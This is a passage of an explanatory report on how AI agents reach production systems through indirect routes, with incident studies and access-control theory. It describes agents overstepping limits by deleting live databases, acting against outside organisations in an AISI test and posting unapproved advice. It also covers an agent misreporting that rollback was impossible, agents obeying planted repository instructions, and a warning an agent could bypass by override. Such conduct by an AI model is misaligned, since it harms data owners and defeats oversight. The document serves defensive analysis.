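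Production can also change long after the agent has finished. Revoking the agent's credential stops it from writing anything new, but a nightly job will still use its own login to run a script the agent left behind.

### Infrastructure definitions and their state files

Many companies describe their servers, networks and databases in text files, which they keep in a repository. A tool such as Terraform compares the files with its record of what exists and works out the changes needed to make the two match. The pipeline runs the tool with rights to create and delete infrastructure, so an agent that can edit these files can indirectly reach the management interface.

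Small edits can destroy live resources. If an agent removes the paragraph that describes a database, the tool normally plans to delete the database. The tool also destroys and recreates a resource when an edit changes a property that the cloud provider can't change in place, so a replacement database would start empty.

Definitions can change permissions too. In a copy of a public repository, Hossen added a block to a Terraform file that a deployment workflow loads indirectly. The block gave a role write access to a storage area that the role could previously only read. The workflow file itself did not change, so a check on that file accepted the edit.

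Terraform records what exists in a state file, which links each entry in the definitions to a real resource. An agent that alters this file can cause damage without changing the definitions. If the file is missing, Terraform tries to create resources that already exist. If someone runs Terraform with the production state file and the staging definitions, it may plan to delete every production resource that staging doesn't have. Terraform can show its plan before acting, but that helps only if someone reads the plan and recognises what the entries refer to. State files can also contain passwords in plain text, so an agent that can read one may obtain a credential.

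### Database migrations

A migration is a script that changes the structure of a database, for example by adding a column to a table. Developers commit migrations with the code that needs them. The pipeline, or the application when it starts, then runs any not yet applied to the database, using a login that can alter tables. An agent can therefore change the database just by adding a file to the right folder.

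Tests on staging are weak evidence that a migration is safe, because staging has little data and nobody depends on it. A script that removes an apparently unused column may pass every test there and then delete years of customer notes in production, and rolling back the code won't restore them.

### Configuration and feature flags

Configuration sets which database a program uses, how long it keeps records or how many times it retries a payment. Changing one of these values can remove a safeguard or direct a correct program to the wrong data. In another demonstration on a copy of a public repository, Hossen lowered the number of human approvals required for high-risk changes from one to zero by changing one line of a settings file. The program that applied the approval policy stayed the same.

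A feature flag is a switch that turns part of a program on or off without a new deployment. The live service reads the flag while it runs, often from a separate flag service with its own permissions. Suppose developers have deployed a routine that deletes inactive accounts but left it switched off until they finish checking it. If an agent turns on the flag to test something else, the deletions start within moments, and no code review takes place because no code has changed.

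### Scheduled jobs, queues and jobs that copy data back

If an agent can edit the spreadsheet that lists which accounts a scheduled job should close, it can make the job close the wrong ones, even without access to the job's script.

A message queue holds requests from one program until another is ready to process them. A worker program that receives "refund booking 4121" sends the money with its own payment credential. It may check only the message's format, because its designers assumed that only trusted programs could use the queue. An agent with permission to add test messages can then issue real refunds. Queues often retry failed messages, so a bad request may also take effect later, after someone fixes the fault that blocked it.

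Companies usually copy data out of production for analysis or testing, but some jobs copy it back. A team might correct customer addresses in an analytics database and have a nightly job write the corrections to the live database. An agent that can write only to the analytics database can change production by the next morning. To find these routes, a reviewer can list every job that writes to production and check who can change its inputs.

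### Other agents and people as carriers

An agent's answer can become the next program's input. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a workflow adapted from the repository of OpenAI's coding agent Codex. An agent reads each new issue (a report or request that a user posts) and suggests labels. A second job reads the agent's answer and applies the labels. Someone who writes a misleading issue can therefore influence what the second job does.

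Wang and colleagues ran an analysis program on 13,392 workflows containing AI tools. It flagged 519 possible weaknesses, of which they judged 496 exploitable. The count covers both cases where another process runs what an agent writes and simpler cases where hostile text steers an agent that has its own tools. Their definition includes effects as small as a wrong label, so we can't tell from the count how many of these workflows could damage a live service.

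Agents in pipelines mostly produce material for others to act on. *GHAgentCI* (Ogenrwot, Delgado Cervantes and colleagues, 2026) identified 9,265 current workflows, of which about 38 per cent appeared to be for reviewing changes, 34 per cent for sorting issues and 6 per cent for writing code. Of the workflows that an issue or comment can start, 85 per cent restrict who can trigger them, but only 19 per cent declare what their token may do. The rest depend on default permissions, which may be narrow or broad. An agent that only trusted maintainers can start may still read a stranger's text, because a maintainer may ask it to examine an issue the stranger wrote.

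The next process may be another agent. *GitInject* (2026) notes that some agents in pipelines can trigger further workflows. They can also leave notes in files that other agents read. A language model receives both instructions and reference material as text and can't reliably tell them apart. When Goel planted instructions in repository files, the agent behaved unsafely in nine of ten runs without safeguards. An agent can also pass on a harmful instruction by mistake. A coding agent with no production access might write "clear the old records after each release" in a project guide, and a deployment agent might later follow that instruction on the live database.

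A person can also run what an agent writes. For example, an engineer with production access might ask an agent why the database is slow, then paste the command it suggests into a terminal. The log would record the engineer's identity, and a review of the agent's permissions would not reveal this route. Unlike a script, the engineer can refuse to run the command, but an engineer who doesn't understand it is a weak check. Barnes, Ghaleb and Hassan (2026) warn in *From Assistance to Agency* that reviewers may trust agents' changes more than they should, but they did not measure this.

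### How much authority companies hand over

Barnes and colleagues use "authority transfer" to mean delegating operational decisions from human-controlled pipelines to agents, within set limits and with ways to intervene. They distinguish data-plane authority, which covers work within a pipeline run, such as writing a patch or repeating a test, from control-plane authority, which covers changes to the pipeline's configuration, deployment policies and approval gates.

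None of the research prototypes and commercial systems they examined gave an agent control-plane authority without human approval. They relied partly on vendors' public documents and did not attempt a complete survey, so individual companies may have granted such authority. They found that safety depended on surrounding controls, such as repository permissions and review of pull requests, and that no system formally verified the agent's behaviour. They worry that companies will expand agents' authority gradually, for example by letting an agent write patches, then edit workflows, then adjust deployment thresholds, because each step might look reasonable by itself.

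The two kinds of authority are harder to separate in a real repository. A patch to a build script looks like data-plane work, but it changes what the pipeline does if a privileged job runs that script. A company that lets its agent write "only patches" still needs to know which files its pipelines load.

### What limits the shared authority

Input checks work best when the privileged process needs only a small amount of data. The refund worker could accept a booking number, look up the amount itself and refuse any booking without an approved refund request. The labelling job could accept only labels from a fixed list. Checks are much less useful when the process has to run whatever code it receives, because harmful code can look like harmless code.

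Review before merging can limit what reaches the later stages if it covers every file the run loads and the pipeline runs the version the reviewer saw. It comes too late for tests that start when a pull request opens. For those, Palo Alto Networks recommends isolated machines with no access to secrets or sensitive systems. Build records don't replace review, because an artefact with an accurate record can still contain a bad change. SLSA's *Threats & mitigations*, part of a framework for protecting software builds, states that version 1.0 doesn't address unauthorised changes submitted through the normal repository interface.

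Separate credentials for tests and deployment reduce the damage from a bad change even when nobody notices it. A test job with no production credential and no network path to production can't delete the live database, whatever its script contains. GitHub's *Deployments and environments* explains how a company can attach production secrets to a named environment, so that only jobs that refer to that environment can use them. If the environment requires approval, a job gets the secrets only after a reviewer approves it. GitHub also gives workflow runs started by Dependabot, its bot for updating software packages, a separate set of secrets from other runs.

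The settings need checking, though. GitHub has an option that lets only protected branches deploy, but if a repository has no protected branches, every branch can. By default, administrators can bypass the protection rules. Jobs on a company's own runners don't run in isolated containers, even when they use environments, so one job may leave behind something that affects another. Separate credentials also don't control what the deployment job installs. If that job takes files from a cache the test job can write to, an unreviewed change can reach production under a credential the agent never had.

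## What have agents done through routes that nobody had planned for?

Agents have wiped live databases, interrupted a cloud service and exposed private data, mostly while doing routine work for the people who owned those systems. Some owners didn't know that the agent could reach production. Others had given it production access on purpose, but an ordinary command then had an effect they didn't expect. The owners who didn't know about the access would have learned of it from a better list of routes, but the others would have learned little.

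### Access that reached further than people knew

Replit lets people build applications by describing them to an AI agent. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin of SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, was building an application there when the agent deleted the production database, which held records of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies.

SaaStr blames the deletion mainly on a shared database. At the time, a Replit application used one database for both development and live use, so a command the agent ran during development acted directly on real data. SaaStr had knowingly let the agent work on a database but hadn't realised it was also the live one. Replit had designed the service that way, so only the customer didn't expect the route.

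Lemkin had also declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change anything, and had repeated the instruction eleven times in capital letters, but this didn't change the agent's permissions. According to SaaStr, Replit offered no way to enforce a freeze, and the planning-only mode it added afterwards still doesn't seem to provide one.

After the deletion, the agent told Lemkin that a rollback would not work. Fortune (2025) reported that he recovered the data anyway, and The Stack quoted Replit's documentation describing a rollback that included database changes. SaaStr calls the agent's answer a lie, but also notes that the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups. The agent may have produced a plausible answer without the facts. An owner who believed that answer could have given up on data that could still be recovered.

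Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced automatic separation of development and production databases. According to Replit's current documentation, the editor works on the development database, while the published application uses the production one.

In December 2025, Amazon's cloud business had a service interruption involving its own coding agent, Kiro. According to The Decoder's summary of a February 2026 *Financial Times* report, four people familiar with the matter said engineers had let Kiro make changes to a customer-facing system, and the agent chose to delete and recreate the environment. The interruption lasted 13 hours. Amazon describes it as brief and limited to one region and one service, Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending. The company says it received no customer inquiries about the interruption, and it calls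 the newspaper's report of a second outage "entirely false".

Amazon attributes the interruption to user error and not to AI, but does not deny in its public statement that Kiro made the change. A spokesperson told The Stack that an engineer had been using a role with "broader permissions than expected", and that Kiro requests authorisation by default before it acts. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have caused the same outage. But a senior employee told the *Financial Times* that the engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervening, which would mean that nobody questioned the deletion before it happened. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access but, as The Stack points out, did not specify whether the rule covers access by agents.

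### Access that people had granted

In February 2026, an AI agent destroyed the live infrastructure of DataTalks.Club, a site for data courses. Alexey Grigorev had allowed the agent to manage that infrastructure, and he takes the blame in his detailed account, *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*.

Grigorev was moving another, smaller website to AWS with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. He already managed the course platform with Terraform. Claude advised him to keep the two projects separate, but he combined them to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

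He had also just changed computers and left the Terraform state file on the old one, so Terraform had no record of the existing infrastructure and began to create it all again. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources, stopped the run, and told the agent to find and delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer so the agent could compare the two sets of resources. The agent unpacked the folder, replacing the current state file with the old one, which listed the production resources.

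The agent then proposed deleting the duplicates through Terraform, because Terraform had created them. Grigorev found this logical and let it go ahead. This might well have worked with the earlier state file, but with the old one, the command destroyed the course platform's database, network, servers and automated snapshots. The database held two and a half years of students' submissions.

Fortune (2026) traces the loss to a setup mistake on a new laptop. That mistake explains the duplicates, but the deletion reached production only because unpacking an archive restored the missing file and changed the target of the next command. Grigorev had knowingly granted every permission involved, but he missed that change.

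AWS restored the database 24 hours after the deletion, from a snapshot that its support staff could find but Grigorev couldn't see. One table contained 1,943,200 rows. He had upgraded his support plan to get a quick response, which added about 10 per cent to his bill. PocketOS, too, got its data back only because its hosting company held a copy that PocketOS could not reach. Grigorev no longer lets agents run Terraform commands, and he now restores a copy of the database every night to check that the backups work.

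In a July 2026 case, a Claude Opus 5 agent reset the live database of a personal web project while repairing its structure, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026). The Russian news article *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the developer had connected the agent directly to the database and let it run commands and fix problems on its own.

The agent used Prisma, a toolkit that manages the structure of databases. For some comparisons, Prisma needs a shadow database, a disposable one that it empties and rebuilds from the project's migration files. The agent gave Prisma the address of the live database instead. Prisma reset all 22 tables, which erased the site's users, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools. Two tables disappeared completely because the migration files were out of date and didn't include them. Unlike Replit's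 agent, this one stopped and told the developer what it had done. The developer recovered or rebuilt most of the content from backups and other sources.

A list of this agent's access would have had one entry, full access to the live database, which the developer already knew about. The mistake was putting the wrong address in a setting. A login without permission to delete tables would have stopped the command whichever address the agent chose.

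In a similar report, *Critical Bug Report*, a user of Google's coding tool Antigravity describes losing an entire live database while Gemini 3.1 Pro was trying to fix an administrator's login. The only explanation, an attempted password reset, came from the agent itself, so the cause is uncertain. Prisma, the company behind the toolkit, mentions a case in which a request to add one field ended with 87 deleted tables because a settings file pointed at production. It also admits that when one of its own warnings blocked an automated run, the error message named the option that would override it, so an agent trying to complete the command could simply use that option.

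### Advice that a person carried out

An agent at Meta caused a security incident in March 2026 without touching the affected systems. The Information, which saw internal messages and an incident report, reported that an engineer asked an in-house agent to analyse a colleague's technical question on an internal forum. The agent posted its answer there without the engineer's approval. An employee followed the advice, and staff could then access sensitive company and user data that they were not authorised to see.

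The exposure lasted nearly two hours according to The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*, and more than two hours according to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating. The company says that nobody mishandled user data and that it has no evidence that anyone exploited the access.

*Nine seconds was all it took*, a later ITPro article, attributes this incident to human error and contrasts it with the PocketOS deletion, where the agent acted alone. The employee did make the change, but the agent had published advice that nobody had approved, and it needed only permission to post on a forum to do so. A colleague reading the forum might reasonably have assumed that an engineer had checked the advice.

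### How often agents overstep in a test

Accidents show that a route exists but not how readily an agent takes it. Goel tried to measure this under controlled conditions in an experiment with GPT-5.1. The agent had tools for running shell commands, making web requests, reading files, writing files and starting a pipeline. Goel ran each of four scenarios ten times without safeguards, then ten times with a simple safeguard designed for that scenario, for a total of 80 runs.

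| Scenario | Unsafe behaviour | Safeguard | Unsafe runs, without and with safeguard | Completed tasks, without and with | Change in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More tools than the task needs | Using the shell when file tools were enough | A list of allowed tools | 4, then 0 | 7, then 6 | +36 seconds |
| Planted instructions | Following instructions hidden in repository files | Filtering the content | 9, then 5 | 10, then 10 | +3,219 seconds |
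| Secrets in the environment | Exposing secrets from environment variables | Removing the secrets | 10, then 0 | 10, then 10 | +23 seconds |
| Chained steps | Running pipeline scripts that sent secrets out | Checking scripts against a policy | 10, then 0 | 10, then 10 | −208 seconds |

Unsafe behaviour occurred in 40 to 100 per cent of the runs without safeguards. That range is high partly because Goel counts any action beyond the intended scope of the task as unsafe, so using the shell for a harmless file operation counts the same as sending a password to a stranger. No secrets leaked in the scenario with the 40 per cent rate.

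Ten runs are too few to estimate rates precisely. If an agent misbehaved in a quarter of all runs, a batch of ten would still show no misbehavior about one time in eighteen. The drop from nine unsafe runs to five is weak evidence that filtering helps. By Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small samples, a gap at least that large would appear about one time in seven even if the filter did nothing. The drops from ten to zero are far too large to be due to chance.

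Those two drops don't show that the agent became more careful, because it can't leak secrets from an environment that contains none. This makes removal a better safeguard than filtering, which leaves the hazard in place and relies on recognising hostile text. Goel also knew each hazard in advance and chose a safeguard to match, while a company has to find its hazards first.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found a larger number of cases by accident. During a cybersecurity evaluation, its staff noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July 2026. AISI found that in 10 of 122 runs, agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the live internet, 19 times in total. Staff contained the incident within about an hour of discovery. According to the institute's technical paper, quoted in Willison (2026), the activity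 began on 25 July, so some of it went unnoticed for up to three days. The attempts failed, and the institute knows of no resulting harm.

The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' safety filters, so they didn't break out of anything, as Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* explains. Of the 19 actions, 17 came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, while the other five models took none. AISI asks readers to interpret the incident "with caution and nuance", and Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* notes that neither model is on sale in the configuration tested. About 8 per cent of runs went out of bounds, but these agents were trying to solve a hacking challenge, so the figure can't be applied to agents that fix bugs or answer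 support requests.

According to Cyera's *The Helpful Agent Problem Part III* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that agents had also reached external systems during its own tests.

### Why nobody can calculate a rate

The accidents that become public are not a random sample. Lemkin, Crane and Grigorev all had an audience and chose to write about their losses. The incidents at Amazon and Meta reached the press through employees and internal documents. The Stack observes that AWS publishes only about one full post-mortem a year. Accidents that people notice at once are also easier to report. A deleted database stops a business, but if an agent changes a few hundred prices, people may not notice the effects or connect them with the agent.

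The AI Incident Database lists three reports of the Opus 5 case. One wrongly dates it to early August, although Antipov had already written about it on 30 July. All three appear to rest on one pseudonymous Reddit post, so counting them as independent confirmations would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

Security companies have tried to count incidents, but their totals need checking. In *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, written for the data security company Cyera, Halamish and Tokarev (2026) collected 7,246 public records dated from September 2023 to May 2026. They sorted the records with Claude Opus 4.7, reviewed the results by hand, and counted 344 verified cases. Of these, 188 involved no outside attacker, a figure that has been widely advertised.

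Halamish and Tokarev use the figure of 188 inconsistently. In one place it is the number of cases in which autonomous systems directly harmed an organisation, and in another the number that involved corporate production environments. The study's three categories contain 59, 22 and 137 incidents, which add up to 218, not 188. The examples include robotaxis that stranded their passengers and a chatbot whose customer records sat in an exposed database, and neither has much to do with an agent finding a route to production. A month after Crane had confirmed the recovery, Halamish and Tokarev also wrote that PocketOS had permanently lost some data. Their subcategory of 65 incidents of deletion and destroyed code is more relevant, but it includes people who lost files on their own computers.

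They found only 27 cases from January to November 2025 and a sharp rise from December, which they plausibly link to the spread of coding agents. The rise doesn't show that each hour of use became riskier, because more use produces more accidents even at the same hourly risk, and press attention leads to more of them being reported.

Surveys do not depend on public reports. Claw Times reports that in research by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, and the company Token Security, 65 per cent of organisations had at least one security incident caused by AI agents within a year. If that is roughly right, the few hundred cases in public collections are a tiny fraction of the total, though the respondents may have counted much smaller events. The figure also does not measure how often incidents happen, because a firm with one incident in a million hours of agent work and a firm with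 one every day would both answer yes.

A useful measure would be the number of accidents per hour of agent work with a given kind of access, but no such rate is known. Calculating it would require a full count of accidents, which companies have reasons to keep private, and usage figures, which are mostly held by vendors. Comparing agents with people would require the same rate for engineers, who also delete databases. Without that comparison, nobody can test Amazon's argument that any developer tool could have caused the same outage, or show that agents make such outages more likely.

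The record also can't reliably show which model is safest. Claude models appear in several of these cases, but that may only be because many developers use them. A single well-documented case is still good evidence that a particular route exists and that the controls around it failed. That may be enough reason for a company with the same setup to act.

The table sorts the cases by whether the people in charge had knowingly granted the access that the agent used.

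| Case | Had people granted the route knowingly? | What they knew | What they had missed | Damage | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | Yes | The agent had full access to the live database | Nothing about the access; the agent used the live database as a disposable one | 22 tables reset | Most content recovered or rebuilt |
| DataTalks.Club, February 2026 | Yes | The agent ran Terraform on a setup that included production | The old state file had replaced the current one | Database, network, servers and visible snapshots deleted | Database restored after 24 hours from a copy only AWS could see |
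| AISI evaluation, July 2026 | Yes, for internet access | The agents could reach the live internet | Agents would act against people and organisations outside the test | None known | Contained about an hour after discovery |
| Replit, July 2025 | No | The agent could change a development database | It was also the live database | Records of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies deleted | Data restored, although the agent had said this was impossible |
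| Kiro at AWS, December 2025 | No, on Amazon's account | The agent could make changes for an engineer | The engineer's role was broader than expected | One service interrupted in one region, for 13 hours according to press sources | Service restored |
| Meta, March 2026 | No | The agent could analyse a forum question | It would post unapproved advice, and a colleague would follow it | Sensitive data open to unauthorised staff for about two hours | Exposure ended; no known misuse |
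| PocketOS, April 2026 | No | The agent could work in staging | A token for the whole account was within its reach | Production volume deleted | Data recovered by the hosting company |

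## Can every route be listed, even in principle?

Crane and Lemkin might have acted differently with a better list of routes. The rules for changing access determine how complete such a list can be. Computer scientists worked out much of the theory in the 1970s, for shared computers. They proved that no method works for every possible set of rules, but that some sets allow a quick and complete check.

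### The access matrix and the safety question

The access matrix is a table with a row for each subject and a column for each object. A subject is anything that can act, such as a user or a running program. An object is anything a subject can have rights to, such as a file or another subject. Each cell lists the rights that one subject has to one object. Take again an agent that can edit a script, which a nightly job then runs with the customer database's password:

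| | Script | Customer database |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | write | |
| Nightly job | read | write |

The matrix shows only current permissions. To find out what could happen later, a reviewer also needs the rules for changing it. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) describes these rules as commands. A command checks that certain rights are present in certain cells, then carries out a fixed series of basic operations, each of which enters or deletes a right, or creates or destroys a subject or an object. For example, a command for sharing files might check that one user owns a file and then enter "read" in another user's cell for that file.

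The safety question is whether some sequence of commands, run from a starting matrix, can enter a right in a cell that didn't contain it. If so, the starting matrix is unsafe for that right. This holds even if the next operation deletes the right, since a program could copy a file in the meantime.

Most systems have an administrator who can give any right to anyone, so a literal answer would nearly always be "unsafe". Harrison and colleagues therefore recommend removing "reliable" subjects, those the owner trusts not to pass the right on, before the test. The result then depends on the owner's judgement of whom to trust.

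### Why no general method exists

Harrison and colleagues proved that the safety question is undecidable, which means that no algorithm can answer it correctly for every matrix and every set of commands. Their proof uses Turing machines, simple mathematical models of a computer. A Turing machine has an endless tape of cells, each containing one symbol, and a head that reads one cell at a time. A fixed table lists, for each combination of state and symbol, which symbol to write, which state to enter and which way to move the head. Mathematicians already knew that no algorithm can determine for every Turing machine whether it will ever reach its final state.

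The proof turns any Turing machine into a protection system:

- Each tape cell that the machine has used becomes a subject. Each subject owns the next one, which keeps the cells in order.
- The symbol in a cell becomes a right that the subject has over itself.
- The machine's current state becomes another right of this kind, which only the subject under the head has.
- Each entry in the machine's table becomes one or two commands. A command checks for the old state and symbol, deletes them, enters the new symbol, and gives the new state to the neighbouring subject. If the head moves beyond the last used cell, the command creates a new subject.

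At most one command can apply at any moment, so the protection system follows the machine step by step. The right that represents the final state appears only if the machine reaches that state. An algorithm that answered every safety question could therefore also determine whether any given Turing machine reaches its final state, which is impossible. Choosing a separate algorithm for each set of commands doesn't help either, because Harrison and colleagues show that there is a fixed set of commands for which no algorithm answers correctly for every starting matrix.

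### Which cases can be decided

The proof depends on commands that can keep creating subjects, because the subjects serve as the endless tape. Without creation, the matrix has a fixed size, and a computer could in principle try every possible matrix. But there can be too many to try. Ten subjects, ten objects and three rights make 300 yes-or-no entries and up to 2³⁰⁰ different matrices, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Harrison and colleagues proved that the case without creation is PSPACE-complete, roughly meaning it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory. All known methods for such problems can take exponential time. Capping the number of identities in a cloud account therefore makes the question answerable, but not necessarily in a useful amount of time.

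They also found an algorithm for systems in which each command performs only one basic operation. Commands can check that a right is present but not that it is absent, so deleting things never helps a right to spread. A command that creates an object can't also give anyone rights to it, so creating many objects doesn't help much either. But few real systems are this simple, since even creating a file and recording its owner takes two operations.

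Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained* says the 1976 result shows that it is "depressingly easy" to design rules that make safety undecidable. The paper warns that people often misread the result as meaning that safety is never decidable, and cites proofs that it is decidable in at least three protection systems.

Harrison and colleagues had tried to prevent this misreading by comparing their result with one about grammars for programming languages. No algorithm can tell whether an arbitrary grammar is ambiguous, yet language designers can prove that their own grammar is not. Similarly, a company needs an answer only for its own system, and it can choose rules that make the answer easier to find.

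### The take-grant model

Jones, Lipton and Snyder (1976), in *A Linear time algorithm for deciding security*, introduced a set of rules of this kind, now called the take-grant model. It represents a system as a graph, in which an arrow from one node to another shows the first node's rights to the second. Only subjects can act, but passive objects can hold rights too, as a folder does when it contains a credential. Besides ordinary rights such as read and write, there are two special ones, "take" and "grant". Four rules change the graph:

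| Rule | What must be true first | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Take | Subject X has "take" over Y, and Y has a right to Z | X gains that right to Z |
| Grant | Subject X has "grant" over Y, and X has a right to Z | Y gains that right to Z |
| Create | X is a subject | A new node appears, with whatever rights over it X chooses |
| Remove | Subject X has a right to Y | X loses that right |

Suppose an agent has "grant" over a pipeline, and the pipeline has "write" over a production database. The agent can hand rights to the pipeline but can't take any from it, so the database may seem out of reach. An example in Snyder (1980), in *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, shows how rights can nevertheless travel backwards along the arrow. Applied to the agent, it has four steps:

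1. The agent creates a folder, with "take" and "grant" over it.
2. The agent gives the pipeline "grant" over the folder.
3. The pipeline puts its right to write to the database in the folder.
4. The agent takes that right from the folder.

When "take" or "grant" connects two subjects, a right can therefore pass between them in either direction if both cooperate. This makes the safety question much easier. An algorithm can treat all subjects connected in this way as one group, called an island, because each member can get any right that another has.

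Passive objects can also connect islands, but only through certain patterns of arrows. For example, a folder is a bridge between two agents if one can put rights into it and the other can take them out. No right passes between them through the folder if both can only take rights out or both can only put them in.

The algorithm only has to check whether a chain of islands and bridges connects the agent to a subject that has the right, or that can take it from an object. It doesn't have to simulate creating new nodes, because a new node is initially connected only to its creator and can't join two separate parts of the graph. The running time grows linearly with the size of the graph.

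This test assumes that every subject cooperates. Snyder also defines theft, in which a subject gains a right without any original holder granting it. Theft is impossible in the pipeline example because the agent would need the "take" right over the pipeline, which nobody has and none of the four rules can create. The agent can get write access only if the pipeline grants it in step 3, so the defender can focus on whether the pipeline would ever copy its credential into a folder.

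Real platforms don't follow these four rules exactly. For example, the model has no deny policies or expiring tokens. Bishop's doctoral thesis, *Practical Take-Grant Systems*, added three extensions and used the model to look for weaknesses in an existing computer system. It concluded that the model can be used this way if properly extended.

### Information that moves without any right

A test of rights can miss an indirect route, as the nightly job shows. Nobody in that system has "take" or "grant", so the agent can never gain the right to write to the database. But it can still change the records by editing the script.

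*The Transfer of Information and Authority in a Protection System* (Bishop and Snyder, 1979) distinguishes two ways of getting information. In a *de jure* transfer, a user gains the right to read it. In a *de facto* transfer, the user gets the information without necessarily gaining that right. In the paper's example, Charlie copies a private file into a mailbox he shares with Baker, perhaps thinking that he is sharing it with Baker alone. Another user, Abel, has a "take" right over Baker, so he takes Baker's right to read the mailbox and reads the copy.

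They add four rules for such transfers:

- *Post*: one subject writes to a place that another reads.
- *Pass*: a subject reads from one place and writes to another.
- *Spy*: one subject reads from a second, which reads from a third place.
- *Find*: one subject writes to a second, which writes to a third place.

The nightly job needs two of these rules. The post rule moves information from the agent to the job through the script, and the pass rule moves it from the job to the database. Bishop and Snyder give a linear-time test for chains of this kind. Bishop's *The Sharing of Rights and Information in a Capability-Based Protection System* gives another for chains that mix movements of rights and information. It also points out that reading and writing are two views of the same flow, so a defender can use the test to check whether anything the agent writes can reach the database.

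A positive answer doesn't show how much the agent can do, because the graph doesn't record what the job does with the script. The graph would look the same if the job only counted the script's lines and stored the total. Bishop and Snyder call their four rules a representative sample and accept that other systems may allow other transfers. A negative answer therefore covers only the kinds of transfer the rules describe.

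### Bounds on authority

Authority depends on what programs do as well as what they are permitted to do, so nobody can calculate it exactly in general. Miller and Shapiro propose calculating upper bounds instead. One bound uses only the arrangement of permissions and assumes every program might do anything its permissions allow. If the agent can't reach the database even under that assumption, the answer is a reliable "no". Otherwise the answer is "maybe", because the programs along the way might never do what the route requires.

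A second bound also takes account of how some of the programs behave, so it can rule out routes that permissions alone leave possible. Miller and Shapiro illustrate this with a small program called a caretaker. Suppose Alice wants to give Bob temporary access to a service. She gives him access to a caretaker, which forwards his requests to the service until she switches the caretaker off. Its permissions would let it give Bob direct access to the service, which he would keep after that. But its code is only a few lines long, and anyone who reads it can see that it never does this.

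A list of everyone with permission to use the service would not include Bob, even while the caretaker was forwarding his requests. A security officer relying on that list would miss him, though nobody had done anything wrong. Alice was following good practice by limiting his access.

*Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) later proposed formal definitions of these ideas. The definitions distinguish what a program can reach now from what it may eventually reach. They also distinguish bounds based on connections alone from bounds that also use behaviour.

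### Whose behaviour a reviewer can rely on

Miller and Shapiro advise using the stricter, arrangement-only bound for potential adversaries, and relying on behaviour only where there is good reason to think one understands it. A language model doesn't meet that standard, even if nobody suspects it of hostility. Its behaviour depends on all the text it reads, some of which may come from strangers, and nobody can read its code to establish what it will never do. Goel's agent often followed planted instructions, but even if it had resisted every one, that would not have justified a "no", because the bound has to hold for every text the model might receive. Instructions such as Lemkin's code freeze don't justify a "no" either.

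The reviewer should therefore assume that the model may request any action its tools allow, in any order. But the reviewer can read the code of the ordinary software around the model and rely on the limits it enforces. For example, if a refund worker looks up each amount itself, that limit holds whatever the model writes.

Some ordinary software can't be treated as "reliable" in the sense used by Harrison and colleagues. A pipeline that runs whatever script it finds may have excellent code, but its effects depend on the script. If an agent can edit the script, the reviewer has to assume the worst about the pipeline too. The same goes for another agent that reads the first one's notes. Removing either from the graph would produce false assurances.

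For an agent with a shell and open internet access, this caution means the strict bound gives "maybe" for almost everything the machine can reach, and the reviewer then has to decide which possibilities to deal with first.

### Least autonomy

In *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, Parisel (2026) offers a way to identify the most serious connections between agents. The principle of least privilege limits each identity to the permissions it needs. Parisel argues that companies should also limit what an agent can cause through other agents, and calls this least autonomy.

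The method starts with meetings. Two agents meet if one can write to a resource that the other can read, or if they can communicate directly. A large company may have a great many meetings, so Parisel gives each one a score, called its influence potential. When agents meet through a resource, the score is the greatest distance between anything the first agent can write and anything the second can read. The distance between two resources is

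F × 2^−(2D + 1)

where D is the depth, in the company's hierarchy, of the smallest unit that contains both resources. F is a multiplier from 1 to 2 for how sensitive they are. Resources in distant departments therefore score higher than resources in the same team.

The security team chooses a threshold, and meetings that reach it become arcs in an influence graph. An agent's effective autonomy includes everything it can reach along these arcs. A system satisfies least autonomy if no agent's reach is too wide, the company has explicitly allowed every arc, and no agents can combine their access or approvals in a forbidden way.

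An arc doesn't prove that a route exists. In Parisel's worked example, one agent writes to a feed of financial rates, and another reads a key for signing software. The agents are connected only through a queue, but the distance between the feed and the key determines the score. Parisel says the score is not evidence that data flows between the two resources or that anything actually happens.

A missing arc doesn't prove there is no route either. In the same example, an agent writes release decisions to a queue, and the agent that requested the release reads them there. Everything involved belongs to one team, so the score is 1.75 × 1/128, or about 0.014. This is below the threshold of 0.21875, the distance between Finance and Engineering, so the graph leaves out a meeting that Parisel calls genuine. Another check still flags the pair, but only because the requesting agent influences the deciding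 one strongly enough to create an arc in the opposite direction.

The method can also miss the nightly job. Suppose the reviewer lists the job as an agent, the coding agent can write only to the script, and the job reads nothing else. The only distance to measure is from the script to itself, so the score is zero, and any threshold above zero removes the arc. The job's ability to write to the database doesn't affect the score, because the formula compares only what the first agent writes with what the second reads. Parisel's limit on how widely one agent's actions may spread might flag the job, but it would not reveal the connection to the coding agent.

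Setting the threshold to zero keeps every meeting, but the score then filters nothing. Parisel also acknowledges that the model doesn't represent time or workflow state, and that it treats reading and deleting the same resource as zero distance apart. The method may help a team decide what to examine first, but it can't support a claim that no other routes exist, and Parisel demonstrates it only on an invented company.

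### What a complete list can mean

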